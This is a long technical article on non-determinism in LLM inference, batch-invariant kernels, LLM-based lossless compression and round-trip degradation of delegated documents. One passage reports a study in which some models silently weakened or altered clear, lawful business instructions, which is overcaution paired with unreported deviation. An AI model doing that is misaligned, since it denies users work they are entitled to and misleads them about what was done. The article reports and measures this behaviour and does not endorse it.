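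Measurements of real models fit this account. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, TinyLlama, on 100 school maths problems in two number formats that round differently. The outputs diverged on 59 problems. The typical gap between the two leading logits was about 0.00001 at the point of divergence, versus 5.9 at a comparable step on problems where the outputs agreed. In 30 of the divergent cases, the two logits were exactly tied in one of the formats.

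### How a busy server changes the answer

Rounding explains how the result can change, but not why the order of addition would differ between two runs of the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab argues against the usual explanation, which is that the many cores in the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most models finish in an unpredictable order. If each core added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, the total would vary from run to run. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says he had believed this explanation "like many others", but finds the lab's case against it convincing.

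The mechanism exists, but models seldom use it when they generate text. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times and got identical results each time. The instruction that accepts contributions in whatever order they arrive is an atomic add, and the computation that turns a context into logits usually contains none. GPU programmers avoid atomic adds by giving each core whole sums to do alone, or by cutting a long sum into pieces and combining the pieces in a set order. (Training is different, because one of its common steps often does use them.)

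The order of addition changes with the number of requests. A server processes many users' prompts together in a batch because that uses the GPU more efficiently. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep every core busy. A small one would leave some cores idle, so the kernel, the small GPU program that runs the operation, may split each sum among several cores. Eight numbers that one core would have added from left to right are then added as two groups of four, which changes the rounding.

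To demonstrate the effect, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows should not affect the result, but some entries differed by as much as 1,669. Differences are not typically this large. The test adds huge positive and negative products that nearly cancel, so the rounding errors are large relative to the result.

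The number of people using the service sets the batch size, which affects the order of addition, and that order sometimes determines which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. If someone could send the server the same requests in the same batches, every reply would repeat. But each user controls only one request, and other users' requests are also part of the input. Replies vary with batch size in the same way on ordinary processors and Google's TPU chips.

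*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on the smaller Qwen3-8B, alone and in four kinds of batch. The output changed at token 58 in a batch of eight identical prompts, but batches of 32 and 128 made no difference. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's GH200 chip, repeating the same computation gave identical numbers at only 30% of positions. The researchers traced this to the attention routine in one Nvidia library, and the variation stopped when they disabled that routine. Fixing only the batch problem may therefore not stop results from varying on some hardware.

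### Fixing the order of every sum

The remedy is batch invariance, which means that a request's result does not depend on the other requests the server is handling. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, state the condition formally. Slightly simplified, it is

F(x, s, M, D, B) = F(x, s, M, D, B′) for all batches B and B′

Here F is the output, x the prompt, s the seed for any random draws, M the model and D the deployment, which includes the hardware and the serving software. Only the batch may change. *CoRun* (2026) gives a similar definition and states explicitly that a request's position within the batch must not affect the output either.

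Thinking Machines Lab had to fix the three operations that add long lists of numbers. Normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the network, was the easiest to fix. One core always handles the whole list for a given token, even if the batch is small and other cores are idle.

Standard matrix multiplication libraries divide the work in different ways depending on the batch. The researchers compiled a single version of the multiplication code and used it for every batch. It ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's library.

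Attention, in which a token draws on the tokens before it, was the hardest step to fix. The software stores results for earlier tokens in a cache, and some kernels add up the cached and new tokens separately. With blocks of 32 tokens, a text of 128 tokens should fill four blocks, but if 80 tokens are cached and 48 are new, they take three blocks and two blocks, or five in total. The fix is to put the new tokens into the cache before the addition starts.

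Attention over a long text is also slow unless several cores share the work. Ordinary software splits the text into as many pieces as will keep the cores busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of each piece instead. With a size of 256, the same text always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

With these changes, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. To measure the slowdown, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B for 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, and 42 seconds with the batch-invariant version, down from 55 seconds with an earlier version.

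### Deterministic modes in 2026

Developers of serving software quickly adopted the idea. On 22 September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, vLLM's main open-source rival. In one test, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, and the new mode produced one. LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging because it was noticeably slower.

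vLLM and SGLang now both have such a mode, but users must switch it on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature a beta and lists the models on which the developers have checked it, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. SGLang's mode also works above temperature zero. According to SGLang's *Deterministic inference*, the same seed always gives the same response and different seeds give different ones, so a team can have varied replies and still repeat any of them. However, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed in all 20 of their tests when another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

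The cost varies greatly with the setup:

| System | Models and hardware | Time compared with ordinary settings |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1.62 times |
| LMSYS, 2025 | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1.34 times on average |
| SGLang's mode, tested by Xin and colleagues, 2026 | 30 and 70 billion parameters, four GPUs | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
| vLLM's mode, tested by Xin and colleagues, 2026 | the same | 2.83 to 10.3 times |
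| Detent, 2026 | the same | 1.01 to 1.22 times |

The last three rows give the time per token under different loads, and the slowest results come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Even so, switching on a standard deterministic mode for a large model may slow it down far more than the 2025 figures suggest.

Detent has less overhead than the standard modes, which keep one conservative kernel for each operation, because it can choose among faster ones. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and only the choice between them depends on the batch. Detent finds the few values that determine the choice and fixes them in advance for the expected traffic. If the traffic changes, the fixed values may no longer suit it. In the worst case Xin and colleagues measured, a mismatch made the server about four times slower than a well-tuned one.

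Other designs leave the fast kernels alone. CoRun adds padding so that every batch has the same number of rows while the model is generating text. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that with batch-invariant kernels, one request that needs determinism slows every other request in its batch, and reports a 56% fall in throughput in one such case. Its system generates tokens with the fast kernels, then recomputes them in a fixed order and discards any that don't match, but only for users who ask for determinism. Xin and colleagues rebuilt LLM-42 and found that it took at least 15% longer than Detent to answer live requests, even when just 2% of them needed determinism. On long documents processed in bulk, it was slightly faster than Detent when no more than 20% of requests needed determinism.

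The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote batch-invariant kernels for its own model. For attention it uses two kernels, one that keeps a text on a single processing unit and one that spreads the text over several, and both add numbers in the same order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead of this as negligible.

Commercial services have mostly moved away from offering repeatable output. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, and its *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* told developers that matching requests would "mostly" give identical outputs if a code identifying the company's current configuration had not changed. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the company is phasing out the setting in one interface and never added it to the newer one.

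Many newer OpenAI and Anthropic models also reject a temperature of zero. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, still lets users set a seed to repeat a reply, but warns that model updates may invalidate the seed. People who need exact repetition now generally have to run a downloadable model themselves.

### What still varies

Even with batch invariance, the text can change if the model or the deployment changes. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may give different numbers, even if each is consistent with itself. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the accuracy and length of models' answers at temperature zero varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The study recommends 32-bit arithmetic, which reduces rounding errors by keeping more digits than the usual 16-bit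 formats.

A server may run the same model in either of two common 16-bit formats, BF16 or FP16. Du and colleagues made repeated runs identical within each format, then compared the formats on the same chip. Depending on the model and task, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats. With Qwen2.5-3B, 19% of answers to school maths problems changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These are small models, and larger ones may have fewer near-ties between candidate tokens on problems that are easy for them.

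The choice of format changed the text of programs far more often than their test results. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises with tests, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text under the two formats only 26.2% of the time, but the programs had the same test result, pass or fail, 97.6% of the time. Most of the differences were presumably like those between GCC's two versions of `increment`, although short tests can miss differences in what programs do.

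Two deterministic systems can also disagree. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B the same maths problems through SGLang's deterministic mode and through Detent. Each was perfectly consistent under heavy load, but one scored 93.63% and the other 94.16%. The gap is too small to show that either is more accurate, though it does show that a repeatable answer may depend on an engineer's choice of kernel, which is unrelated to the question.

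Changes of model are harder to avoid. According to its *Release notes*, Anthropic gave two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. The replacement may respond differently to the same prompt. Anthropic's *Migration guide* notes, for example, that Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than Opus 4.6, and that Opus 5 writes longer replies by default than earlier Opus models. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them, but a customer of a hosted service has to switch when the company retires the model.

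### Repeatable and still wrong

Van Doren predicted that a programmer who switched to a deterministic model would still see all the usual errors. Xin and colleagues came close to testing this, using maths instead of programming. They sent the server the 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, eight at a time, 64 at a time and all at once.

Under SGLang's ordinary settings, changing the load altered Qwen3-30B's text on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. In deterministic mode, neither model's output changed, but Qwen still got the same 84 problems wrong at every load, and Llama got the same 70 wrong.

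Accuracy hardly differed between the two modes. Qwen scored 93.63% in deterministic mode and between 93.71% and 94.01% without it. Some of the apparent errors come from faulty problems in GSM8K. On a corrected set of 1,209 problems, the models scored between 96.1% and 97.1%, which still leaves at least 35 wrong answers. Van Doren's prediction holds here because rounding had only been deciding near-ties, and it changed about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

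Repeatability can make an error harder to notice. A user who asks an ordinary server the same question twice and gets conflicting answers knows that at least one is wrong. A deterministic server repeats its first answer, which the user may take as confirmation. To check whether the answer varies, the user has to change something, such as the seed or the wording.

The guarantee doesn't cover changes of wording, because the formula for batch invariance has the same prompt x on both sides. "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and "Tell me about the physicist Richard Feynman" are different inputs, and a perfectly repeatable model may treat them differently. A new word in the prompt can also shift the logits by any amount, whereas a rounding error is tiny and can reverse only a very close choice between tokens. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, the two wordings of the scheduling problem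 produced differently structured code, and fixing the order of addition would not have prevented that.

A batch-invariant server would make the effects of rewording a prompt easier to measure. On the ordinary server, load alone changed Qwen's answers to 2.5% of the maths problems. If a researcher reworded those problems and found that 3% of the answers changed, most of the difference could have come from other people's traffic. On a batch-invariant server, every change would be due to the wording. Researchers could send several paraphrases of each programming task to such a server, run the resulting programs on the same inputs, and count the tasks on which the programs behaved differently.

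### What repeatability is good for

Repeatable output most helps the people who build and maintain models. vLLM's documentation lists debugging first among the uses of its batch-invariant mode. If the output changes after an engineer changes the serving software, a deterministic server rules out load as the cause. DeepSeek's engineers say that deterministic training similarly helps them find the numerical cause when a training run goes wrong.

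Regression tests, which check that an update has not broken anything, benefit in the same way. A team can store a model's replies to a few hundred prompts and compare them with the replies after an update. That comparison would have been nearly useless on Xin and colleagues' ordinary server, because 60% of Qwen's texts changed with the load alone. In deterministic mode, a changed reply would suggest that the update caused the change, but someone would still have to judge whether the new reply was worse.

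The clearest measured benefit is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One program usually writes the answers while another recomputes their probabilities to compute the adjustment, and the two may round differently. When Xin and colleagues trained a small model with ordinary software, its average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 over about 200 steps. When both programs used the same kernels and settings, the reward rose to 0.843. The experiment shows that mismatched rounding can ruin training, but not how often it does, because they chose a training recipe already known to collapse.

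Repeatability also makes an audit possible. Someone with the same model, hardware and settings can run a request again and check whether every bit of the output matches. If it does, the provider probably used the model it claimed to use. As with a reproducible build, a match is evidence of the output's origin but not of its quality. Outsiders can't run this check on OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models, because the companies do not release the weights.

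For someone who only wants a program to stay the same, saving it is much easier. A file of generated code is as fixed as one that a person typed, whatever the temperature was when the model wrote it. Programmers can test it, trace a bug through it and repair one line without disturbing the rest. The file also remains usable after the model is retired. Fowler complains that a stored prompt gives different results each time, which is a good reason to store the code as well.

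Once programmers save the generated code, they have to maintain that file, because it, and not the prompt, determines what the software does. If they edit the prompt and generate the program again, their tests and reviews of the old file may not apply to the new one. If they edit the file, they are back to working on code, which treating the model as a compiler was supposed to let them avoid. Programmers can delete a compiled program and rebuild an equivalent one from the source, but if they delete a model's saved program and keep only the prompt, they may get back a program that behaves differently.

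## Language models used as real decompressors

In the strict version of the decompressor comparison, getting a program back exactly from its prompt also requires storing which token came next at each step. A good model can make that record very short.

### Turning a text into one number

Compression programs save space by giving likely things short codes and unlikely things long ones. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, showed that the ideal code length for something with probability p is −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half costs one bit, a token with a probability of one quarter costs two, and a nearly certain token costs almost nothing. In the four-word example, "all" costs 1.18 bits, "the" 1.60, "your" 2.74 and "that" 3.64. The ideal length of a whole text is the sum of these costs:

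L = −Σₖ log₂ p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

Here xₖ is the k-th token, and p is its probability given all the tokens before it. Developers train language models to minimize this same sum on the training text, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better.

Files store whole bits, so a token that needs 1.18 bits would have to take 2, and rounding up every token this way would waste much of the saving. Arithmetic coding rounds only once, because it turns the whole text into a single number between 0 and 1. In the four-word example, the encoder gives "all" the range from 0 to 0.44, "the" 0.44 to 0.77, "your" 0.77 to 0.92 and "that" 0.92 to 1. If the word is "the", the encoder keeps the range from 0.44 to 0.77 and divides it among the candidates for the next token. If the next token has a probability of 0.5 and comes first in the list, the range shrinks to the lower half, 0.44 to 0.605.

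Any number in that range identifies both tokens. The encoder picks a short one, such as 0.5, which takes four binary digits here. In theory the two tokens need only 2.6 bits, so rounding adds 1.4 bits, but it would add about the same amount to a text of a thousand tokens. The decoder runs the same model, finds that 0.5 lies in the range for "the", writes that word, and repeats the process with the longer context.

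Researchers had used neural networks for compression since the 1990s. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested large, already trained models as compressors, and much of the later work builds on theirs. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size. The common compression program gzip reduced it to 32.3%, or to 48.1% when limited to the same short pieces as the model. Chinchilla also compressed pieces of photographs better than the PNG format and recorded speech better than the FLAC format, although its training data was almost entirely text.

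These figures leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a compressed file that included it would be about 140 times as large as the original text. Gzip's code takes up a few kilobytes. A language model saves space only if the sender and receiver already have it or if the text is terabytes long, and a compressed file can't be decompressed if its owner loses the exact model that made it.

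### A difference of one thousandth

The decoder must compute the same ranges as the encoder. Suppose the encoder gives the symbol A the range from 0 to 0.500 and B the rest, but the decoder, running on a machine that rounds differently, gives A only 0 to 0.499. If the encoder encodes A as 0.4995, the decoder outputs B instead. It then adds B to the context, so the model predicts from the wrong text and every later range is wrong too.

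Most code numbers would still give the correct first symbol, but later symbols would soon be wrong. For example, 0.3 stands for A on both machines, but it lies 60% of the way through the encoder's range and 60.12% of the way through the decoder's. As the ranges narrow, that gap doubles with every further bit of the file, so after about ten bits it is as wide as the whole range. Armstrong, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Fundamental Limit*, warn that differences below one ten-millionth can make an archive unrecoverable. At the same rate of doubling, a difference of that size would take about 23 bits to grow as wide as the range, and their system stores more than 30 characters of ordinary text in 23 bits.

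In *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, Adler and Tang (2026) compressed 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short excerpts from Jane Austen's *Emma* on one Apple laptop, using Llama 3.1 and ordinary arithmetic coding, then decompressed them on another Apple laptop with a different chip. None of the files decompressed correctly. An article about *Crush*, a Russian film from 2009, turned into an advertisement that began "Crushers, Breakers and Grinding Mills". An article about a genus of trilobites kept its initial G and continued in Hindi, apparently about an industrial company.

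In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, rounding changed "Queens, New York" to "New York City", and either would have satisfied a reader. A decompressor has only one correct output, so the same kind of error corrupts the file. Strict decompression is the clearest case where non-determinism is the real obstacle.

### Making both ends agree

One remedy is to stop the model's results from varying. About a year before building LLMc, a University of Washington group discussed making such a compressor, but a colleague pointed out that they would first have to make the model deterministic. After Thinking Machines Lab published its batch-invariant kernels in September 2025, the group needed only a few hundred more lines of code. LLMc compressed Wikipedia, stories and scientific abstracts more than ZIP and LZMA, two standard methods, did.

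Because LLMc stores ranks, it is less fragile than arithmetic coding. A tiny change in the scores affects a rank only if two tokens swap places. But swaps happen, particularly far down the list where many unlikely tokens have similar scores, so LLMc still needs the special kernels. Those kernels do not guarantee identical scores on different chips, and differences between chips were the problem with the laptops.

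Adler and Tang's method, PMATIC, tolerates small disagreements between the encoder and decoder. It gives every token a fixed string of bits (17 bits for Llama 3.1, which has 128,256 tokens) and encodes the string one bit at a time. The model's token probabilities determine the chance that the next bit is a 1. PMATIC divides the scale from 0 to 1 into equal bins and replaces that chance with the centre of its bin. With four bins, a chance of 0.482 falls between 0.25 and 0.5, so the encoder uses 0.375. If the decoder computes 0.478, that falls in the same bin, so the decoder also uses 0.375.

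This fails near the edge of a bin, because 0.500 and 0.499 can fall on different sides. The encoder therefore sends a helper bit before each real one. A helper bit of 0 means the decoder uses the centre of its bin. A 1 means the chance is within the tolerance of an edge, so the encoder and decoder both use that edge. In the example with A and B, the helper bit would be 1 and both machines would use 0.5. The bins are more than four times as wide as the tolerance, so the decoder can always identify which edge the encoder used. Helper bits are nearly always 0, so they take little space to store.

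The table gives the compressed size as a fraction of the original, using Llama 3.1 in all but the last row.

| Method | Wikipedia sample | *Emma* | Files recovered on the second laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic coding | 0.078 | 0.061 | None |
| PMATIC, tolerance 0.001 | 0.135 | 0.110 | None |
| PMATIC, tolerance 0.01 | 0.249 | 0.211 | All |
| gzip | 0.460 | 0.485 | Not part of the test |

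Making the laptops agree made the compressed files much larger. With a tolerance of 0.01, the compressed Wikipedia sample is about three times as large as with ordinary arithmetic coding, and across all the models and texts, helper bits made up about a third of the compressed files. The result is still little more than half the size of gzip's. However, Adler and Tang cut the novels into pieces of 5 kilobytes, which puts gzip at a disadvantage because it works by finding repetitions. On Delétang and colleagues' full gigabyte of Wikipedia, LZMA2 compressed the text to 23.0% of its original size, slightly better than PMATIC did on its smaller sample.

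Adler and Tang proved that PMATIC always recovers the text if the two machines' probabilities never differ by more than the tolerance. As with CompCert's theorem, someone has to establish that the condition holds in practice. When Adler and Tang compared the laptops' scores, a tolerance of 0.01 covered most tokens but not necessarily all. The 150 recovered files are therefore good evidence that PMATIC works on that pair of laptops, but the proof does not guarantee that it works on every pair.

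Armstrong and colleagues use a simpler fix, rounding every score to three decimal places and computing the probabilities on the main processor. They report that this makes recovery exact on any hardware. But rounding alone leaves the problem that helper bits solve, because two nearly equal scores can still round differently: 1.23449 becomes 1.234 and 1.23451 becomes 1.235. If each of the roughly 128,000 scores per token differed by one ten-millionth, around a dozen would round differently. The fix may work on the machines they tried, but it doesn't guarantee exact recovery on all hardware.

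Hu and Tang (2026), in *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch*, drop arithmetic coding to tolerate larger differences between the encoder's and decoder's predictions. Their encoder groups tokens by probability. For each token, it sends the group, followed by just enough of the token's bit string to distinguish it from every other token the decoder might place in that group. The method also produces smaller files than gzip.

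All these systems are slow because the model has to run for every token, both to compress and to decompress. Armstrong and colleagues' version takes about 2,600 times as long as Zstd, a fast conventional compression program. They consider it suitable only for archives that people rarely open.

### The bits a prompt leaves out

A poor model makes a compressed file larger without making the restored text less accurate. If the model gives "all" the highest probability but the text has "the", the file contains the bits needed to recover "the". The file and the model together determine every token, so nobody has to proofread the result, provided that the compressor and decompressor use the same probabilities.

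A prompt doesn't include such corrections. Suppose a model writes a reply of 1,000 tokens, and each token takes 0.5 bits on average to encode, given the prompt. Recovering that exact reply would require storing 500 bits, or about 63 bytes, in addition to the prompt. Without those bits, something else has to determine which tokens are chosen.

In ordinary sampling, random numbers determine the choices that the user's prompt leaves open. If those choices are equivalent to 500 coin tosses, the chance that a second run gives exactly the same reply is 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰, a number with 151 digits. A fixed seed repeats the same random numbers, but the user chose the seed without knowing what text it would lead to. At temperature zero, the model's weights determine every choice, so the reply repeats, but the user has specified no more of it than before.

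The half-bit figure is only an illustration. In the four-word example, specifying the next word takes 1.75 bits on average at a temperature of 1 and about 0.3 bits at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature makes the choice of word depend less on the random numbers and more on which words the model rates as most likely.

Many of the 500 bits may not matter. In a program, some of them determine variable names and the wording of comments. The request for a function that adds one to a number leaves open whether the number is whole or decimal, whether the function changes it in place, and what happens at the largest value. If each is an even choice between two options, they add up to three bits, which a user could supply in one sentence. The 500 bits measure how much of the text the prompt left open. For a user who cares only about the program's behaviour, the prompt may have left far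 less open.

### What expansion cannot add

A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what any expander can do about the missing choices. Let W be what the writer wants, X the prompt and Y the output. The mutual information I(W; X) measures, in bits, how much the prompt reveals about what the writer wants. If the output depends on the writer's wishes only through the prompt, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

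Anyone who has the prompt could run the model themselves, so they cannot learn anything about the writer from the output that they couldn't already have worked out.

Suppose the writer of the `increment` request is equally likely to want any of the eight versions, and the prompt specifies only that the number is whole. The finished function fixes all three choices, but two of them are guesses, and the chance that both are right is one in four. Someone who studied the function would still have only one bit of information about what the writer wanted. Because the function is longer and more definite than the prompt, readers can mistake the guesses for instructions.

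A model can still guess well within the limits of the inequality. If nine writers out of ten want the function to return a new number, a model that always does so will usually be right. The prompt then leaves out only 0.47 bits on that point, compared with one bit if writers were evenly split. Models learn such habits from enormous amounts of text, which is a large part of why short prompts work as well as they do. A model can also add facts the writer never knew, such as the steps of an encryption method, because the inequality limits only information about the writer and these facts are about the world.

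The limit also depends on two conditions. The random numbers must be unrelated to what the writer wants, as they nearly always are. The model must also see nothing besides the prompt that reflects the writer's wishes, and this condition often fails. A coding assistant, for example, may read a project's existing files, its tests and earlier conversations, and the limit then applies to all of these together with the prompt. Each yes-or-no answer to a question from the model can add at most one bit, and a user who rejects a draft and explains why adds more.

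*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a small model improves after getting answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Haiku, a small Claude model, attempted a problem, asked the larger Opus ten questions about its attempt, and then revised its answer. On geometry problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, Haiku corrected 37.3% of its failures using Opus's answers and 28.1% when it answered the questions itself. On a set of competition problems, it corrected more with its own answers (10.8%) than with Opus's (6.9%). Much of the benefit therefore came from having another try. Answers from a person who knows what they want might be more useful, because the model can't work out a private preference by thinking longer.

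The same inequality applies to compilers, since machine code contains no more information about what a programmer wants than the source does. The argument is therefore not an objection to language models in particular. The difference between the two is still that prompts, unlike C programs, have no fixed meaning.

Models can also fall short of the limit by discarding information in the prompt. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as writing up payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or changed the instructions without saying so in 42.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7%. The average for the other 13 models was 5.8%. Adding detail to the prompt would not reliably prevent this error, because the missing detail was already there.

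### Models as blurred copies

People sometimes describe a language model as a lossy compression of its training text, like a photograph saved at low quality. The description is partly right, because the weights take up far less space than the text and models can reproduce famous passages. Armstrong and colleagues' system needed 0.39 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland*, which almost certainly appeared many times in its model's training text. It needed 0.75 for recent news that was not in the training text.

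The second figure also shows how picturing the model as a store of blurred copies can mislead. Gzip needed 2.70 bits per character even for *Alice*, far more than the model needed for unfamiliar news. A store of blurred copies would not predict unfamiliar text so well unless it also held general patterns of language and fact. Chinchilla's results on photographs and speech are further evidence of such patterns.

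Anyone can measure how much a lossy photograph has lost by comparing it with the original. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a chatbot's reply usually has no original to compare it with, and that users cannot tell whether someone has altered it on the way. They use this by having a model rewrite a reply more concisely before compressing it, which reduces the file to about 3% of its original size, half of what they get without the rewrite. Whether the rewrite loses anything important depends on what the reader needed from the reply, and there is no general way to measure that. Researchers need a task with a known original to test a model for loss.

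### Sending documents there and back

The standard test of a lossless compressor is a round trip: compress a file, decompress it and compare the result with the original. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way by asking it to change a document and then undo the change, though they usually compare meaning instead of exact characters.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate 450 short English texts into another language and back 100 times in a row. One news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. After ten round trips through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined, and the slabs had become a large rock. After 100, a small car had received compensation for a collision with the rock, and there had been an explosion.

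Translating through French did much less damage than translating through Thai. Lower temperatures and stricter instructions also reduced the drift, so randomness accounts for part of it. The models had seven to nine billion parameters and were released by 2024, and current ones translate far better. The experiment is most useful for showing how errors build up. Each translation started from the previous one alone, so by the data-processing inequality, no later step could restore the driver once he had disappeared from the text.

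Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, ran a larger test on the kind of work people delegate to models. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation, and wrote pairs of instructions in which the second reverses the first. In one pair, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. Each instruction went to the model in a fresh session. A full run had ten round trips, or 20 instructions.

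The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field, with 100 as a perfect score. The recipe program compares ingredients, steps and tips, so changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Separate programs were necessary because general measures of similarity, including another language model's judgement, agreed poorly with these detailed comparisons.

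| Model | After 2 instructions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one loss of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

Most round trips preserved the document almost perfectly, but a few lost 10 to 30 points or more at once, and these large failures caused about 80% of the total damage. The averages suggest a more gradual decline than individual runs showed. Someone who found the first few results perfect would have learned little about the next one. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the leading ones tended to leave it in place with errors, which are harder to notice.

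Missing information cannot explain most of these losses, because the model had the whole document and the researchers had designed each change to be reversible. A careful editor could have restored everything. The losses grew with the length of the document. After 20 instructions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Giving the models tools to read files, write files and run code didn't help, and GPT 5.4's score fell slightly, from 71.5 to 68.3. *DocOps* (2026), a separate benchmark in which models edit files in their native formats, also found that results got much worse on longer tasks and when the model had to preserve a file's structure.

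Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the experiment as a stress test and notes that its simple set-up lacked the checks that commercial products can add between steps. Few people ask for ten reversals in a row. A score of 75 also does not mean that a quarter of the words are wrong. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably lose less, since only 16 months separate the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. A ZIP file, by comparison, loses nothing after any number of round trips, and its checksum would reveal an error if one occurred.

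Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98 after 20 instructions. Microsoft puts the average loss on Python below 1%. Laban and colleagues suggest that models do best in fields where a computer can check the answers during training. But each of these tests began with a finished program for the model to preserve, whereas a programmer who starts with a request has no original to compare the result with.

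## One programming task, many different programs

A programmer who has no original to check a program against can still send the same request again and compare the results. Researchers have run such experiments since 2023. The most useful ones run the programs as well as comparing their text, because programs that look different can do the same thing, as GCC's two versions of `increment` do, and changing one word can change what a program does.

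### The first measurements

In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 each of 829 programming problems five times. The problems came from HumanEval and two harder collections, APPS and CodeContests. The researchers ran all five programs on each problem's tests and recorded the programs' output, so they could also see whether two wrong programs were wrong in the same way.

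| | HumanEval | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 500 | 165 |
| Average share of tests passed | 63% | 42% | 16% |
| Average share of tests on which two programs agreed | 67% | 47% | 27% |
| Problems with no test on which all five agreed | 47.6% | 51.0% | 75.8% |
| The same, at temperature zero | 18.3% | 27.4% | 43.6% |

All rows except the last are for the default temperature of 1. In the fourth row, one program that crashes on every test is enough to prevent five-way agreement, even if the other four are identical, so Ouyang and colleagues overstate the result when they take it to mean that the five programs had "completely different semantics". The pairwise figures in the third row are a fairer measure of how much the programs differed. Even so, on almost 40% of the HumanEval problems, one of the five programs passed every test and another passed none, so someone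 who asked only once could have received either.

Setting the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement between programs but did not eliminate it. When the researchers asked for five programs in a single request at temperature zero, the programs almost always gave the same outputs. The remaining variation therefore arose between requests, which fits Thinking Machines Lab's later explanation that server load affects how numbers are rounded. On CodeContests, the programs were no more correct at temperature zero, passing 15% of tests compared with 16% at the default temperature.

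Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured changes in wording separately from changes in the answer. They gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. One set asked whether a series of directions leads back to the starting point. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of those questions, but the same text on only 46%. In college mathematics, it gave the same answer every time on half the questions and the same text on none. Longer replies varied more, so programs would probably vary more too, since they are usually much longer than an answer to a multiple-choice question.

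### Has the variation shrunk?

Disagreement between programs written for the same task has almost certainly fallen since the 2023 experiment, at least on short, exactly described tasks. If a test has one correct output, all programs that pass it agree on it, so disagreement has to fall as success rates rise. The evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have rerun the experiment on current models. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports sets of 50 runs of the same coding request, under three conditions, on three Claude 4.5 models. Each set produced between 3 and 21 distinct files, but the differences were superficial, and every version got full marks on the study's own measure.

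Longer tasks still produce large differences. Developers now often give them to a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and revise its work over many steps. The result of each command becomes part of the context for the next step, so a small early difference can lead the agent to choose a different file and a different repair.

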